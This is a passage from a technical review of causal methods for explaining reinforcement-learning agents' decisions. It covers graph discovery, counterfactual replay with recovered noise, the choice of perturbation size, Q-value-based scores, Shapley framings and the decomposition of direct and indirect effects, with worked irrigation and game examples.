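A better argument for their arrow from X to D is that if someone moved the finish line while the car was driving, D would jump and X would not, whereas the reversed equations would make X jump instead. Nobody moved the finish line in the experiment, though. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) makes the general point that an equation such as D = X_goal − X has no direction of its own. The direction depends on the other equations in the system and on which quantities are set from outside.

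Linking X and D with a constraint instead of an arrow avoids the problem. Neither can then change without the other, so both get the same score whichever comes first in the equations. This agrees with the equal peaks and gives a more convincing reason for them, which is that X and D are one quantity under two names. The simplest course is to merge them into a single feature called position and report one score.

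### Ways to obtain a graph

The most direct source for the graph is somebody who knows the environment. Wang and colleagues rely on this kind of knowledge, as do Madumal and colleagues. If the environment is a simulator, its code shows which variables are used to compute which others, although the order of computation can be arbitrary, as in the car example. Drawing the graph by hand is laborious, since eight features, as in Lunar Lander, have 56 possible arrows among them, and 14 features have 182.

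A second family of methods looks for conditional independence in data, meaning pairs of variables that stop being related once certain others are held fixed. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the best-known of these methods, the PC algorithm, and then divides credit among the features with a modified Shapley value. The algorithm starts by connecting every pair of variables. It removes a connection whenever the two variables turn out to be independent given some set of the others, trying larger and larger sets. It then looks for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour and become related when that neighbour is held fixed, which means both arrows must point into the neighbour. Further rules orient some of the remaining connections, and the rest stay undirected.

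In the toy field, humidity, crop weight and water are all directly connected, so the algorithm removes no connections and finds no pattern that would orient an arrow. The policy acts after receiving the state, so the arrows from humidity and crop weight must point to water, but the direction of the arrow between humidity and crop weight is still unknown. Ng and colleagues handle such cases with a second algorithm, IDA, which estimates the effects in every graph that fits the data. Humidity's total effect would be 7 if the arrow points to crop weight and 1 if it points the other way. The two values are worth reporting separately, because their average of 4 is wrong in both graphs.

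The PC algorithm recovered the right graph in both of Ng and colleagues' synthetic datasets, but those datasets suit it. In one, smoking and stress are independent of each other and both affect coffee drinking and the risk of lung cancer, a pattern that reveals the directions of the arrows. The algorithm was also fast, taking 0.26 seconds on a medical dataset with 31 features, compared with 366 seconds for the credit calculation. It assumes that no hidden variable affects two of the measured ones, and that every independence in the data comes from a missing arrow. The second assumption fails for features that contain the same information. Once D is known, X gives no further information about the car's action, so the algorithm removes the connection between X and the action. Once X is known, D gives no further information either, so the algorithm may also remove the connection between D and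 the action, leaving the braking without a cause in the graph.

Additive-noise methods can sometimes find an arrow's direction from its two variables alone. They assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, and check which direction fits. Suppose humidity H is spread evenly between 0 and 10, the noise U is spread evenly between −3 and 3, and the crop's weight is C = 3H + U. At every humidity, the weight varies by the same amount around 3H. But the range of possible humidities depends on the weight. A weight of 15 could come from any humidity between 4 and 6, while a weight of 33 could come only from a humidity of 10, so the arrow must run from humidity to weight.

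Wang and colleagues mention these methods as an option. The methods would require few assumptions beyond those Wang and colleagues already make, because their approach uses additive noise to work out what the noise was on a given day. The methods fail if the relation is a straight line and both the humidity and the noise follow a bell curve, since both directions then fit equally well. They also don't help with the car, because an exact definition leaves no noise to examine.

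Even if an algorithm can single out a graph from the data, that graph may be wrong for the purpose. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* warns that identifying a graph this way doesn't guarantee correct predictions about real interventions.

### A world model learned from an agent's experience

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn a graph while the agent explores. Their world model, a learned simulator of how the environment responds to actions, has arrows only from the current state and action to the next state and to outcomes such as a crash. They assume that the features of the next state are independent of one another once the current state and action are known. This rules out arrows between features of the same step, so the direction of every arrow follows from the order in time. They draw an arrow from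 a current feature to a next-step feature if a test shows that the first still helps to predict the second when all the other current features and the action are held fixed.

The researchers then fit a network for each next-step feature that shows which of the arrows matter under a particular action. In an environment they designed to contain misleading correlations, this method recovered 99.3 percent of the dependencies correctly. Running the discovery separately for each action gave 97.0 percent, since each action then had less data. Using the network without a causal graph gave 90.0 percent. These results are good evidence for testing before fitting, but they come from one simple environment whose true graph the researchers knew.

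Yu and colleagues' other experiments show that the graph can miss influences when an agent explores too little. In a StarCraft II task in which the agent builds soldiers, the graph had no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect the money. The agent had rarely tried building more workers, so the data contained too little evidence of their effect. In Lunar Lander, the method found no cause for whether the craft comes to rest. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that resting isn't important to the policy, but they acknowledge that it could just as well mean there was too little data.

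When used to explain a watering decision, this approach would include the arrow from today's humidity to tomorrow's crop weight but no same-day effect through the crop. It would also miss the link between the two lamps, which violates the independence assumption.

### CausalXRL

CausalXRL, which Zhang and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, replaces the independence tests with estimates of how much each feature changes each of the others. Experts first choose features that people can understand. They propose features separately, debate them while looking at replays, and vote. For MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which two sides gather resources and build armies, the features are the numbers of each type of unit on each side. The data then determine the arrows between features.

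The method then takes every ordered pair of features, such as barracks and archers. It fits a model that uses the number of barracks and all the other features to predict how much the number of archers will change by the next recorded state. The model, known as BART, adds up many small decision trees and also gives a range of uncertainty. The method compares the prediction for an average number of barracks with the prediction for a number that is one standard deviation higher. If the middle 95 percent of the estimated differences lies entirely above or below zero, it draws an arrow from barracks to archers. This gives a global graph for the agent's play as a whole. Repeating the comparison for one moment gives a local graph, with a number on each arrow.

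The number of models grows as n², where n is the number of features. Zhang and colleagues give a worst case on the order of n^(k+2) independence tests, where k is the largest number of neighbours any feature has. With 14 features and k = 3, n² is 196 and n^(k+2) is about 538,000. The difference in running time was much smaller but still large, as the last column shows.

| Environment | Features | Accuracy in percent: CausalXRL / decision tree / linear model | F1 score in percent: CausalXRL / decision tree / linear model | Seconds to build the graph: CausalXRL / FCI / PC |
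|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 91.4 / 94.1 / 88.5 | 91.6 / 94.6 / 90.0 | 0.1 / 0.8 / 1.7 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 88.7 / 85.1 / 81.3 | 86.6 / 84.7 / 80.2 | 0.3 / 5.1 / 12.6 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 90.2 / 88.3 / 81.5 | 90.7 / 88.4 / 81.1 | 0.5 / 8.7 / 23.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 86.0 / 80.3 / 75.3 | 85.9 / 82.2 / 74.5 | 0.5 / 7.4 / 20.9 |

FCI is related to the PC algorithm but allows for hidden variables. Accuracy is how often each method correctly predicted the trained agent's action, and the F1 score accounts for both missed actions and false alarms. CausalXRL predicted each action from the features with arrows into it, weighting each feature by the strength of its arrow. It did better than a single decision tree in three environments and worse in CartPole.

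These figures are weaker evidence for the graphs than they look. BART sums many trees, which usually predicts better than using one tree, so some of the advantage may come from BART and not from the causal graph. A comparison with BART on all the features would have separated these two effects. The test also covers only the arrows into the action. Indirect effects depend on the arrows among the features, and a graph in which all of those are wrong could still predict the action well.

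Zhang and colleagues also ran a study with eight experienced players of strategy games. The players watched a clip, wrote down the influences they noticed and compared them with the global graph. They then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next, using either the local graphs or SHAP values with the freedom to look through earlier states. Each player answered under both conditions, with different questions in each. They got 8 out of 8 right with the local graphs and 4 out of 8 with SHAP values. On a five-point scale, the local graphs averaged 4.63 for helping players understand the agent and 4.38 for containing enough information. The global graphs averaged 4.50 and 3.75 on the same measures.

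Zhang and colleagues describe the study as exploratory. An obvious limitation is that players with a graph of influences could nearly read off the answer to one question, which was what type of unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. The study supports the idea that players find such graphs useful, but it can't establish that the arrows are correct.

The method also assumes that the chosen features include everything relevant. In MicroRTS this seems doubtful, because unit counts omit positions, which affect both which units get killed and what the agent builds next. Zhang and colleagues did add elapsed time as a feature, so that features that tend to change at the same stage of a game wouldn't appear to influence each other.

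In a check of the uncertainty threshold, widening the interval from 90 to 95 percent removed five arrows, including those from the blue base to blue workers and from the red barracks to red heavy units. Those two arrows were correct, because bases produce workers and barracks produce heavy units in the game. The standard setting guards against false arrows but also removes some true ones, and every lost arrow sets an indirect effect to zero.

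### Signs of a bad graph

A cycle among same-step edges is the easiest fault to spot. Wang and colleagues' printed equations for the field contain one if they are read as describing a single day, because crop weight and the water given depend on each other. Presumably the water affects the next day's weight, so giving each variable a date removes the cycle. The same remedy works for CausalXRL, which found that blue heavy units and blue ranged units each reduce the other. This loop is a trade-off over time, since building more of one type leaves less for the other at the next step, though one of the players at first took it for a contradiction.

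A missing common cause shows up as correlated noise. After fitting the equations, one can calculate each day's noise terms and compare them across features. If the crop is heavier than its equation predicts on the same days that radiation is higher than predicted, something outside the graph probably affects both. The best solution is to add the missing variable. If nobody measured it, the effect along that path may be impossible to estimate from records alone.

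If one feature can be computed exactly from the others, as D can from X, their relationship has no noise. Any arrow between them is then a convention, and the importance of at least one of them will depend on which convention the researcher picked.

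## Computing a feature's total importance for one action

Wang and colleagues use a causal graph to compute how much each feature mattered for a particular action. They replay the moment with one feature slightly changed and the original noise terms kept the same. The feature's total importance is the change in the action divided by the change in the feature.

### The procedure

1. Run the agent many times and record the state and the action at every step. The irrigation simulation supplied 10,000 recorded steps and a simplified game of Blackjack about 76,000.
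2. For each variable, fit an equation that predicts it from its direct causes in the graph. Wang and colleagues used linear regression for the car and Lunar Lander, and small neural networks for the field and Blackjack.
3. Take the moment to explain, and subtract each equation's prediction from the value the variable really had. The remainders are the noise terms for that moment.
4. Choose a feature and set it to its actual value plus a small amount δ, ignoring its own equation.
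5. Recompute every feature downstream of it, in the order of the arrows, adding back the same noise terms. All other features keep their actual values.
6. Recompute the action from the new state, with its own noise term added back.
7. Divide the absolute change in the action by δ.

As a formula, the score for feature i is

w(i) = |A(S_i = s_i + δ, with noise u) − a| / δ

where a is the action the agent took, s_i is the feature's actual value and u stands for the noise terms from step 3. Repeating steps 4 to 7 for each feature gives the importance vector. As in the car example, Wang and colleagues also subtract δ and average the two scores. Each feature therefore needs two replays, or 16 for the eight features of Lunar Lander.

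The second step includes an equation for the action, even though Wang and colleagues assume that the policy is available. Feeding the new state to the real policy is safer because it avoids the errors of a fitted equation. If only recordings exist, the noise term at least corrects for the equation's error at that moment. For example, if the equation predicts 15.4 units of water on a day when the agent gave 16, the noise term is 0.6. Adding it back keeps the action at 16 when the feature is unchanged.

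### A worked example

One example in the paper has three features and a variable V that the policy never receives. With the constants that Wang and colleagues chose, the equations are

S2 = 2·S1 + U2

S3 = −V + U3

A = S1 − 2·S2² + 3·S3 + Ua

At the moment to explain, S1 is 0.50, S2 is 0.86 and S3 is −0.88. The first equation predicts an S2 of 1.00, so U2 must be 0.86 − 1.00 = −0.14. The noise in the action, Ua, is −0.23. The action is then

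A = 0.50 − 1.48 − 2.64 − 0.23 = −3.85

The paper prints 3.83. The difference in the second decimal comes from rounding, but the missing minus sign must be a misprint, since the two largest terms are both negative.

Now raise S1 by δ = 0.1, to 0.60. S2 responds and becomes 1.20 − 0.14 = 1.06, so its square rises from 0.740 to 1.124. The action changes by

0.1 − 2 × 0.384 = −0.668

and dividing by 0.1 gives −6.68. A saliency method leaves S2 at 0.86, so the action rises by 0.1 and the result is +1. The two methods disagree about the direction of the influence as well as its size.

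For a very small δ, the direct effect is still +1. The indirect effect is −6.88, because a unit of S1 adds 2 units of S2, and each unit of S2 changes the action by −4 × 0.86 = −3.44. The total is −5.88.

Wang and colleagues also give a general formula for the importance of S1. With their constants it becomes

1 − 4 × (2 × (2 × 0.50 + δ) − 0.28) = −5.88 − 8δ

which agrees with both results. It also confirms that S2 enters the policy squared, although the text calls the example linear. In a linear model, the score would depend on neither the state nor δ.

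| Variable raised by 0.1 | Total change in the action, per unit | Saliency, per unit |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | −6.68 | 1 |
| S2 | −3.64 | −3.64 |
| S3 | 3 | 3 |
| V | −3 | None, since V is not an input |

S1 ranks last by saliency and first by total effect. Because the official scores are absolute values, a user would see only 1 and 6.68 and might conclude that saliency had underestimated S1's influence, when the two values actually have opposite signs. It's better to keep the sign, although averaging signed rates could give zero if an action falls both when a feature rises and when it drops. Absolute values prevent that cancellation, but reporting the effects of the rise and the drop separately avoids both problems.

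### Why an average over the noise won't do

Without the recovered noise, an intervention gives only an average, which can be misleading for a particular day. In the toy field, humidity on the day in question was 2, the noise in crop weight was 1 and the agent gave 16 units of water. If the noise averages zero, setting humidity to 3 gives an average crop weight of 9 and an average of 21 units of water. Comparing 21 with 16 suggests an effect of 5 instead of 7, because the calculation raises humidity but also removes the noise that had made the crop unusually heavy that day.

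One could instead compare the average action at a humidity of 3 with the average action at 2. In the toy field this gives 7, the right answer, because the noise in a linear model cancels out. It doesn't cancel in the worked example, where the total effect of a small change in S1 is 1 − 8·S2 and S2 depends on the noise. With S1 at 0.50, the average effect over all values of U2 is −7, compared with −5.88 at the moment being explained.

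The average can have the wrong sign. If U2 had been −1.2, S2 would have been −0.2, and increasing S1 would have raised the action by 2.6 per unit. With the bell-curve noise used in the paper, the effect is positive in about 19 percent of moments when S1 is 0.50.

### When the noise can be recovered

Step 3 works because Wang and colleagues assume additive noise. Once a variable and its causes are known, subtraction gives the only possible value of the noise. In their Blackjack simulation, the noise in the player's hand is the card drawn. If the hand went from 12 to 17, the card was a 5, and a player who had held 13 would have reached 18 with the same card.

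The noise can also be recovered from some equations that don't simply add it to the signal. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies the class of equations in which, for any given values of the causes, each value of the noise produces a different value of the variable, so the equation can be solved for the noise. This class includes models in which the causes also change the size of the noise, and models that apply an invertible function to the sum of signal and noise.

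The form matters for the answer. Suppose crop weight varies more on humid days:

C = 3H + (H/2)·U

With a humidity of 2 and a weight of 7, U is again 1. At a humidity of 3, the crop would have weighed 9 + 1.5 = 10.5 and the agent would have given 24 units of water, so the total effect is 8 instead of 7. We could tell which equation is right from enough days of records, because the spread of crop weights grows with humidity under only one equation.

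Other differences leave no trace in the records. Suppose U is warmth, which is as likely to be above zero as the same amount below, and which speeds growth on dry days but encourages mould on humid ones:

C = 3H + U when H is below 2.5

C = 3H − U when H is 2.5 or more

At every humidity, this equation produces the same crop weights, with the same frequencies, as the original equation C = 3H + U, so even an experiment that set the humidity could not distinguish the two. But U was 1 on the day in question, so under the new equation a humidity of 3 would have given a crop weight of 8 and 19 units of water. The total effect is therefore 3, instead of the 7 given by the original equation.

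Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that the records determine the counterfactual under two conditions. The noise must be independent of the variable's causes, and it must always push the variable in the same direction, which the mould example violates. They also prove versions of this result for some cases with hidden common causes, where other variables in the data make up for the missing independence. Additive noise always satisfies the second condition, but using it means assuming that whatever helped the crop today would have helped it just as much on a more humid day.

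The recovered noise can be in different units from the true noise. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) shows that a learned model gives correct counterfactuals if its noise is an invertible relabelling of the true noise. For instance, if a model stores 2U instead of U, its equation for crop weight adds half the stored number, and the crop still weighs 10 at a humidity of 3.

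Where additive noise doesn't fit, Wang and colleagues suggest a generative network that learns its own noise. This makes the equations more flexible, but the data still can't distinguish the mould example from the original equation, because a network could learn either one and fit the data equally well.

### Features that take only a few values

Recovery usually fails for features with a handful of possible values, because many values of the noise lead to the same result. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, give an example with four outcomes, which could be four grades of crop condition:

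| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at today's humidity | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability at a higher humidity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Today's crop is grade 2. We can model the grade by dividing the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per grade, each as long as that grade's probability, and letting a random number pick a segment. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, today's number must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and at the higher humidity those numbers all fall in grade 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, they all fall in grade 4. Both models match every probability in the table, but each gives a different counterfactual grade with probability 1.

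The first answer is odd because the higher humidity makes grade 3 less likely and leaves grade 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule it out with a condition they call counterfactual stability, which allows the outcome to switch from the observed grade to another only if the other grade's probability grew by a larger factor than the observed grade's. Here the outcome may switch only to grade 4.

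They then propose the Gumbel-max model, which satisfies this condition. It adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each grade's probability and picks the grade with the highest sum. To explain today's crop, one draws many sets of random numbers for which the model picks grade 2 at today's humidity, then reuses them with the new probabilities. The model picks grade 2 again in 77 percent of the draws and grade 4 in the other 23 percent. The importance score then has to average over these draws, which include only noise that could have produced what actually happened, rather than over all noise.

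The Gumbel-max model is one of many that fit the data. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) computes the lowest and highest counterfactual probability across all of them. In one of its small examples, an outcome normally has a probability of 0.6 from a certain state. Given what happened elsewhere, its counterfactual probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the Gumbel-max model gives 0.65. Lally and colleagues find this increase unreasonable, because the outcome could have occurred in the observed case but did not, and that should hardly make it more likely in the counterfactual one. Ruling out such increases and requiring counterfactual stability narrows the range to exactly 0.6, but no data can test either condition.

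*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, October 2026) widened the bounds to allow for probabilities estimated from a limited number of recordings. Both papers treat the whole state as one variable and look for actions that would have led to a better result, so neither produces an importance vector. Bounds would still suit an importance vector, because when an indirect path runs through a feature with a few possible values, a range reflects what is known more accurately than a single number.

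This problem affects one of the experiments by Wang and colleagues. In Lunar Lander, the only indirect paths run through leg contact, which is either 0 or 1, but the equations come from linear regression with additive noise. Suppose the equation predicts a contact of 0.7 for a leg that is touching the ground, so the noise is 0.3. If a slightly higher position lowers the prediction to 0.65, the replay adds the same noise and gives a contact of 0.95. No leg can be in that state, and the policy was never trained on such an input. The scores that distinguish the method from saliency in this experiment therefore depend on the leg-contact equations, which are the least suitable ones.

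### Choosing δ

In the worked example, the importance of S1 depends on the size of the change:

| δ | Score when S1 rises | Score when S1 falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5.96 | 5.80 | 5.88 |
| 0.1 | 6.68 | 5.08 | 5.88 |
| 1 | 13.88 | 2.12 | 8.00 |

Averaging the two directions removes the dependence on δ for the two smaller changes, because the errors from the squared term cancel. It fails for the largest change, because raising S1 by 1 lowers the action by 13.88 and lowering S1 by 1 also lowers it, by 2.12. Taking absolute values hides the fact that both effects have the same sign.

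Wang and colleagues advise making δ as small as computationally feasible. That suits a smooth policy like this one, but not a policy with a threshold. For the car that has 105 metres left and brakes at 100, any δ below 5 metres leaves the action unchanged and gives the distance a score of zero, the same as a feature with no path to the action.

A large δ can also push a feature beyond its possible range, or into states missing from the recordings, where the fitted equations are guesses. In Blackjack even the smallest change is large, because a hand can only change by whole points and its total is at most 21. A player either has a usable ace or doesn't, so Wang and colleagues switch that feature's value.

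They also warn against comparing importance vectors computed with different δ. If a comparison is necessary, they suggest dividing all the scores by the highest score across features and time steps. This makes the highest scores equal, but it can't recover an influence that a small δ missed. Their experiments are also harder to repeat because the paper gives δ as 0.1 of a feature's range in one appendix and 0.01 in another. The journal version by Wang and colleagues repeats both figures.

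Choosing δ to fit the question often makes more sense. For example, a farmer who wonders why the agent watered more than yesterday can set humidity to yesterday's value and see how much the agent waters. With a threshold policy, the smallest change that alters the action is usually more informative than a score. An explanation like "The car would have braked if it had been 5 metres further along" doesn't require choosing δ.

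### Action, probability or Q-value

Subtracting one action from another makes sense when actions are amounts, such as litres of water, but less sense in Lunar Lander, where the four actions are to fire one of three engines or do nothing. Any numbers assigned to these actions are arbitrary, so the size of the difference between them is meaningless. If the policy chooses its actions at random, one can instead measure the change in the probability of the action it took. A feature that lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6 then gets credit even though the most likely action stays the same. This doesn't help with a deterministic policy, whose probabilities are always 0 or 1.

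For such cases, Wang and colleagues offer a second score based on the Q-value. This is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. The score replaces the change in the action with the change in the Q-value:

w_Q(i) = |Q(new state, new action) − Q(old state, old action)| / δ

The Q-value usually changes even when the action does not. In Blackjack, Wang and colleagues found that explanations based on the Q-value were more reasonable than those based on the action, because a one-point change in the hand rarely altered the decision.

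But the Q-value also responds to features that have nothing to do with the decision. Crop pests reduce the harvest, for example, whatever amount of water the agent gives. Wang and colleagues show the problem with a task that lasts one step. There are two features between −1 and 1, and the agent chooses an action a in the same range. Its reward is

R = 100·S2 + a·S1

The best policy is to choose −1 when S1 is negative and 1 otherwise, so it doesn't depend on S2. Suppose S1 is 0.5 and S2 is 0.2. The agent chooses 1 and the Q-value is 20.5. Raising S1 by 0.1 makes it 20.6, for a score of 1. Raising S2 by 0.1 makes it 30.5, for a score of 100. S2 therefore appears a hundred times as important as S1, even though only S1 affects the agent's choice.

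The action-based score correctly picks S1, as Wang and colleagues say, but only near the threshold. When S1 is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, changing either feature by δ doesn't change the action, so both score zero. When S1 is 0.05, lowering it by 0.1 switches the action from 1 to −1, and S1 gets an average score of 10.

A better measure for this task is the gap between the Q-values of the two extreme actions:

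Q(a = 1) − Q(a = −1) = 2·S1

S2 raises both Q-values equally, so it drops out. S1 scores 2 everywhere, near the threshold or far from it.

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, had already built a saliency method on relative Q-values. In one of their chess positions, removing White's queen makes every move much worse, so a method based on the raw Q-value marks the queen as important, even though it plays no part in the tactic behind the chosen move. They convert the Q-values into shares that add up to 1:

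P(a) = exp(Q(a)) / sum of exp(Q) over all actions

In the task above, with −1 and 1 as the only actions, raising S1 from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chosen action's share from 0.731 to 0.769, while changing S2 has no effect. But the shares depend on the units of reward. If every reward were 100 times larger, the chosen action's share would be almost exactly 1 at both values of S1, and S1 would seem not to matter. The plain gap would grow by a factor of 100, but S1 would still rank above S2.

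Puri and colleagues tested their maps on 40 chess players, giving each 15 puzzles. The players solved 72 percent of the puzzles with these maps, 57 percent with no map and 25 percent with maps based on the raw Q-value of the move. The last figure suggests that an explanation based on the wrong measure can be worse than none, although the paper's text inconsistently describes the raw Q-value maps as marginally better than no map. The full method also reduces the score of a piece that mainly affects the value of other moves, which I would hesitate to copy into a causal score.

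A piece that makes the best alternative worse can help explain why the agent didn't play something else. The method changes one square at a time, so it measures only direct effects. To include indirect effects, one can compute the gap or the shares at the replayed state from step 5, where the downstream features have responded to the change.

### Behaviour, outcome and prediction

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, explain why these measures disagree. They separate three things one might want to explain about an agent: its behaviour, the outcome of that behaviour, and a prediction of that outcome. For behaviour, they use the probability of an action, or the average action if actions are continuous. For the outcome, they use the expected future reward, and for the prediction, an estimate of that reward.

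The main example is a vehicle that follows road signs. At the first junction, the sign points right, but both turns lead to the destination by routes of equal length. The direction on the sign explains the behaviour, because the vehicle turns right in response to it. It doesn't explain the outcome, since the vehicle would have done equally well by turning left. At the second junction, a wrong turn takes the vehicle off the map, so the direction matters for both the behaviour and the outcome. The distance on the sign helps an observer predict how much reward is still to come, even if the vehicle never uses it to steer.

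To find a feature's contribution to the outcome, Beechey and colleagues hide the feature from the agent but leave the real state unchanged. The reward can then change only because the agent acts differently. Wang and colleagues compute their Q-value score by changing the state itself and evaluating it again, which makes the score closer to an explanation of a prediction.

The task with reward 100·S2 + a·S1 shows the difference. The table uses the same state as before (S1 = 0.5, S2 = 0.2). The last three rows give Shapley values, assuming that the features vary evenly and independently between −1 and 1 and that the agent chooses only between −1 and 1.

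| Measure | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the action, per unit | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the Q-value, per unit | 1 | 100 |
| Change in the gap between Q-values, per unit | 2 | 0 |
| Credit for behaviour | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credit for the outcome | 0.5 | 0 |
| Credit for the prediction | 0 | 20 |

An agent that can't see S1 chooses each action half the time, so seeing S1 raises the probability of the right action from 0.5 to 1 and the expected reward from 20 to 20.5. Hiding S2 changes neither value. When predicting the reward, S2 contributes 20 and S1 contributes 0, because the 0.5 the agent gets from S1 here equals the average.

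Beechey and colleagues note that several earlier papers computed Shapley values for an agent's value function, and warn against treating them as explanations of behaviour. In noughts and crosses between two perfect players, every position leads to a draw, so the predicted reward is always zero and every square gets a Shapley value of zero. Yet when the opponent has two in a row, those two marks are why the agent has to block.

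They acknowledge that their own scores aren't causal effects. They mainly use conditional Shapley values, which can credit a feature for carrying the same information as another. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of feature combinations doubles with each added feature. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) train neural networks to approximate the results.

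Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based score by default and the Q-value score as a supplement, a distinction that is also useful with the replay method. For a deterministic agent with only a few possible actions, the gap between Q-values is a better supplement because it still concerns the choice the agent made. The raw Q-value is more suitable for explaining what made the agent's situation good or bad.

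## Separating the direct route from each indirect one

Wang and colleagues' score combines humidity's direct and indirect routes in a single number. In their example of a finished explanation, humidity gets 0.8, while crop weight and radiation get 0.1 each. A farmer can't tell from the 0.8 whether the agent reacted to the humidity or to the crop weight. The farmer can't tell from crop weight's score of 0.1 either, because one unit of humidity might add many units of weight.

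In the toy field, the policies A = H + 2C and A = 7H both give humidity a total effect of 7. If the humidity sensor reads one unit too high, the first policy adds 1 unit of water and the second adds 7. Telling such policies apart requires repeating the replay with the change sent along only some of the arrows.

### Natural direct and indirect effects

Let h be the humidity on the day in question and h′ the altered humidity. C(h) is the crop weight at humidity h with that day's noise, and A(h, c) is the water the policy gives for humidity h and crop weight c. In this notation, Pearl defines the two effects as

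natural direct effect = A(h′, C(h)) − A(h, C(h))

natural indirect effect = A(h, C(h′)) − A(h, C(h))

For the policy A = H + 2C, the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is 6, as before. A sensor that reads one unit too high produces the direct effect, since the crop's real weight doesn't change. The indirect effect occurs when the day is more humid than yesterday but the sensor is stuck at yesterday's reading.

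Pearl calls these effects "natural" because the mediator takes the value it would have had anyway. A controlled direct effect holds the mediator at a value the researcher picks. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and whose treatment works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the treatment is zero, since without treatment this patient takes no aspirin. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the patient is given aspirin with or without the treatment. Under a policy that sets the amount of water by multiplying humidity by crop weight, an extra unit of humidity adds 7 units of water when the crop weighs 7 and 1 unit when it is a seedling weighing 1. An explanation of the policy's action on a particular day should use the 7-unit effect, because the crop in the field weighed 7 that day.

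Measuring a natural effect in people is hard because it would require testing the same patients with and without the treatment. A simulated agent makes this easier because one can run the same day twice with the same random numbers.

### When the parts don't add up

Take a policy that multiplies two features, A = S1·S2, where S2 always equals S1. Now move S1 from 1 to 2:

| What changes | S1 received by the policy | S2 received by the policy | Action | Change |
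|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Direct route only | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Indirect route only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Both routes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 2, but the total is 3. The remaining 1 comes from interaction, because a higher S1 increases the effect of each unit of S2. In *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators*, Gao, Li and Luo (2022) write this remainder as the action with both routes changed, minus the action with each route changed alone, plus the original action. Here that is 4 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 1.

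Pearl restores the sum by using the reverse change for one of the parts:

total(1 → 2) = direct(1 → 2) − indirect(2 → 1)

For the reverse indirect effect, S1 and S2 start at 2 and the action at 4. The policy keeps receiving 2 for S1, while S2 falls to the value it would have if S1 were 1. The action drops to 2, a change of −2, so the total is 1 − (−2) = 3. One can also reverse the direct effect instead:

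total(1 → 2) = indirect(1 → 2) − direct(2 → 1)

This again gives 1 − (−2) = 3. Both sums are correct, but the first assigns 1 to the direct route and 2 to the indirect one, and the second does the opposite. Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, point out that choosing between them means deciding which route gets the interaction, and that the choice is often somewhat arbitrary. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, avoids the choice by reporting the interaction as a third part. That seems better for an agent too, since a user who reads "direct 1, indirect 1, both together 1" learns how much of the effect comes from the interaction, which neither two-way split shows.

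The remainder can be the whole effect, with the direct and indirect effects both zero. *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Mackenzie, gives the example of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it, and *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats the example. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so the direct and indirect effects are zero even though the treatment works. The same happens under the policy A = S1·S2 if S1 moves from 0 to 1 and causes S2 to do the same. Changing only one of them leaves the action at 0, while changing both raises it to 1.

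For a smooth policy, the interaction becomes negligible when the change is small. If S1 rises from 1 to 1.1, the total change is 0.21, of which each route supplies 0.1 and the interaction only 0.01. With a threshold, the interaction can be the whole effect. Suppose the irrigation agent opens a second valve whenever H + 2C exceeds 22.5. On the day in question the sum is 16. The direct route alone raises it to 17 and the indirect route alone to 22, so neither opens the valve. Together they raise it to 23, and the valve opens. Someone who computed only the two separate effects would get zero for both and wrongly conclude that humidity did not affect the valve.

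Curvature alone doesn't cause a remainder. In the previous section's worked example, the policy squares S2, yet the parts add up exactly for any step because the policy adds the S1 and S2 terms instead of multiplying them.

### Routes that work against each other

In that example, S1 had a direct effect of +1 per unit and an indirect effect of −6.88, for a total of −5.88. People often summarize such results as the "proportion mediated", the indirect effect divided by the total. Here it is 117 percent, which leaves −17 percent for the direct route. Shellenberger (2024) warns in lecture slides that the proportion is nonsensical when the two effects have opposite signs, and that nobody should rely on it alone as evidence for or against mediation.

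| Policy | Direct | Indirect | Total | Indirect share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = H + 2C | 1 | 6 | 7 | 86% |
| Worked example (S1) | 1 | −6.88 | −5.88 | 117% |
| A = −5H + 2C | −5 | 6 | 1 | 600% |
| A = −6H + 2C | −6 | 6 | 0 | undefined |

The indirect effect is 6 for all three irrigation policies, but its share of the total effect is 86 percent for the first, 600 percent for the second and undefined for the third, only because the direct effect differs.

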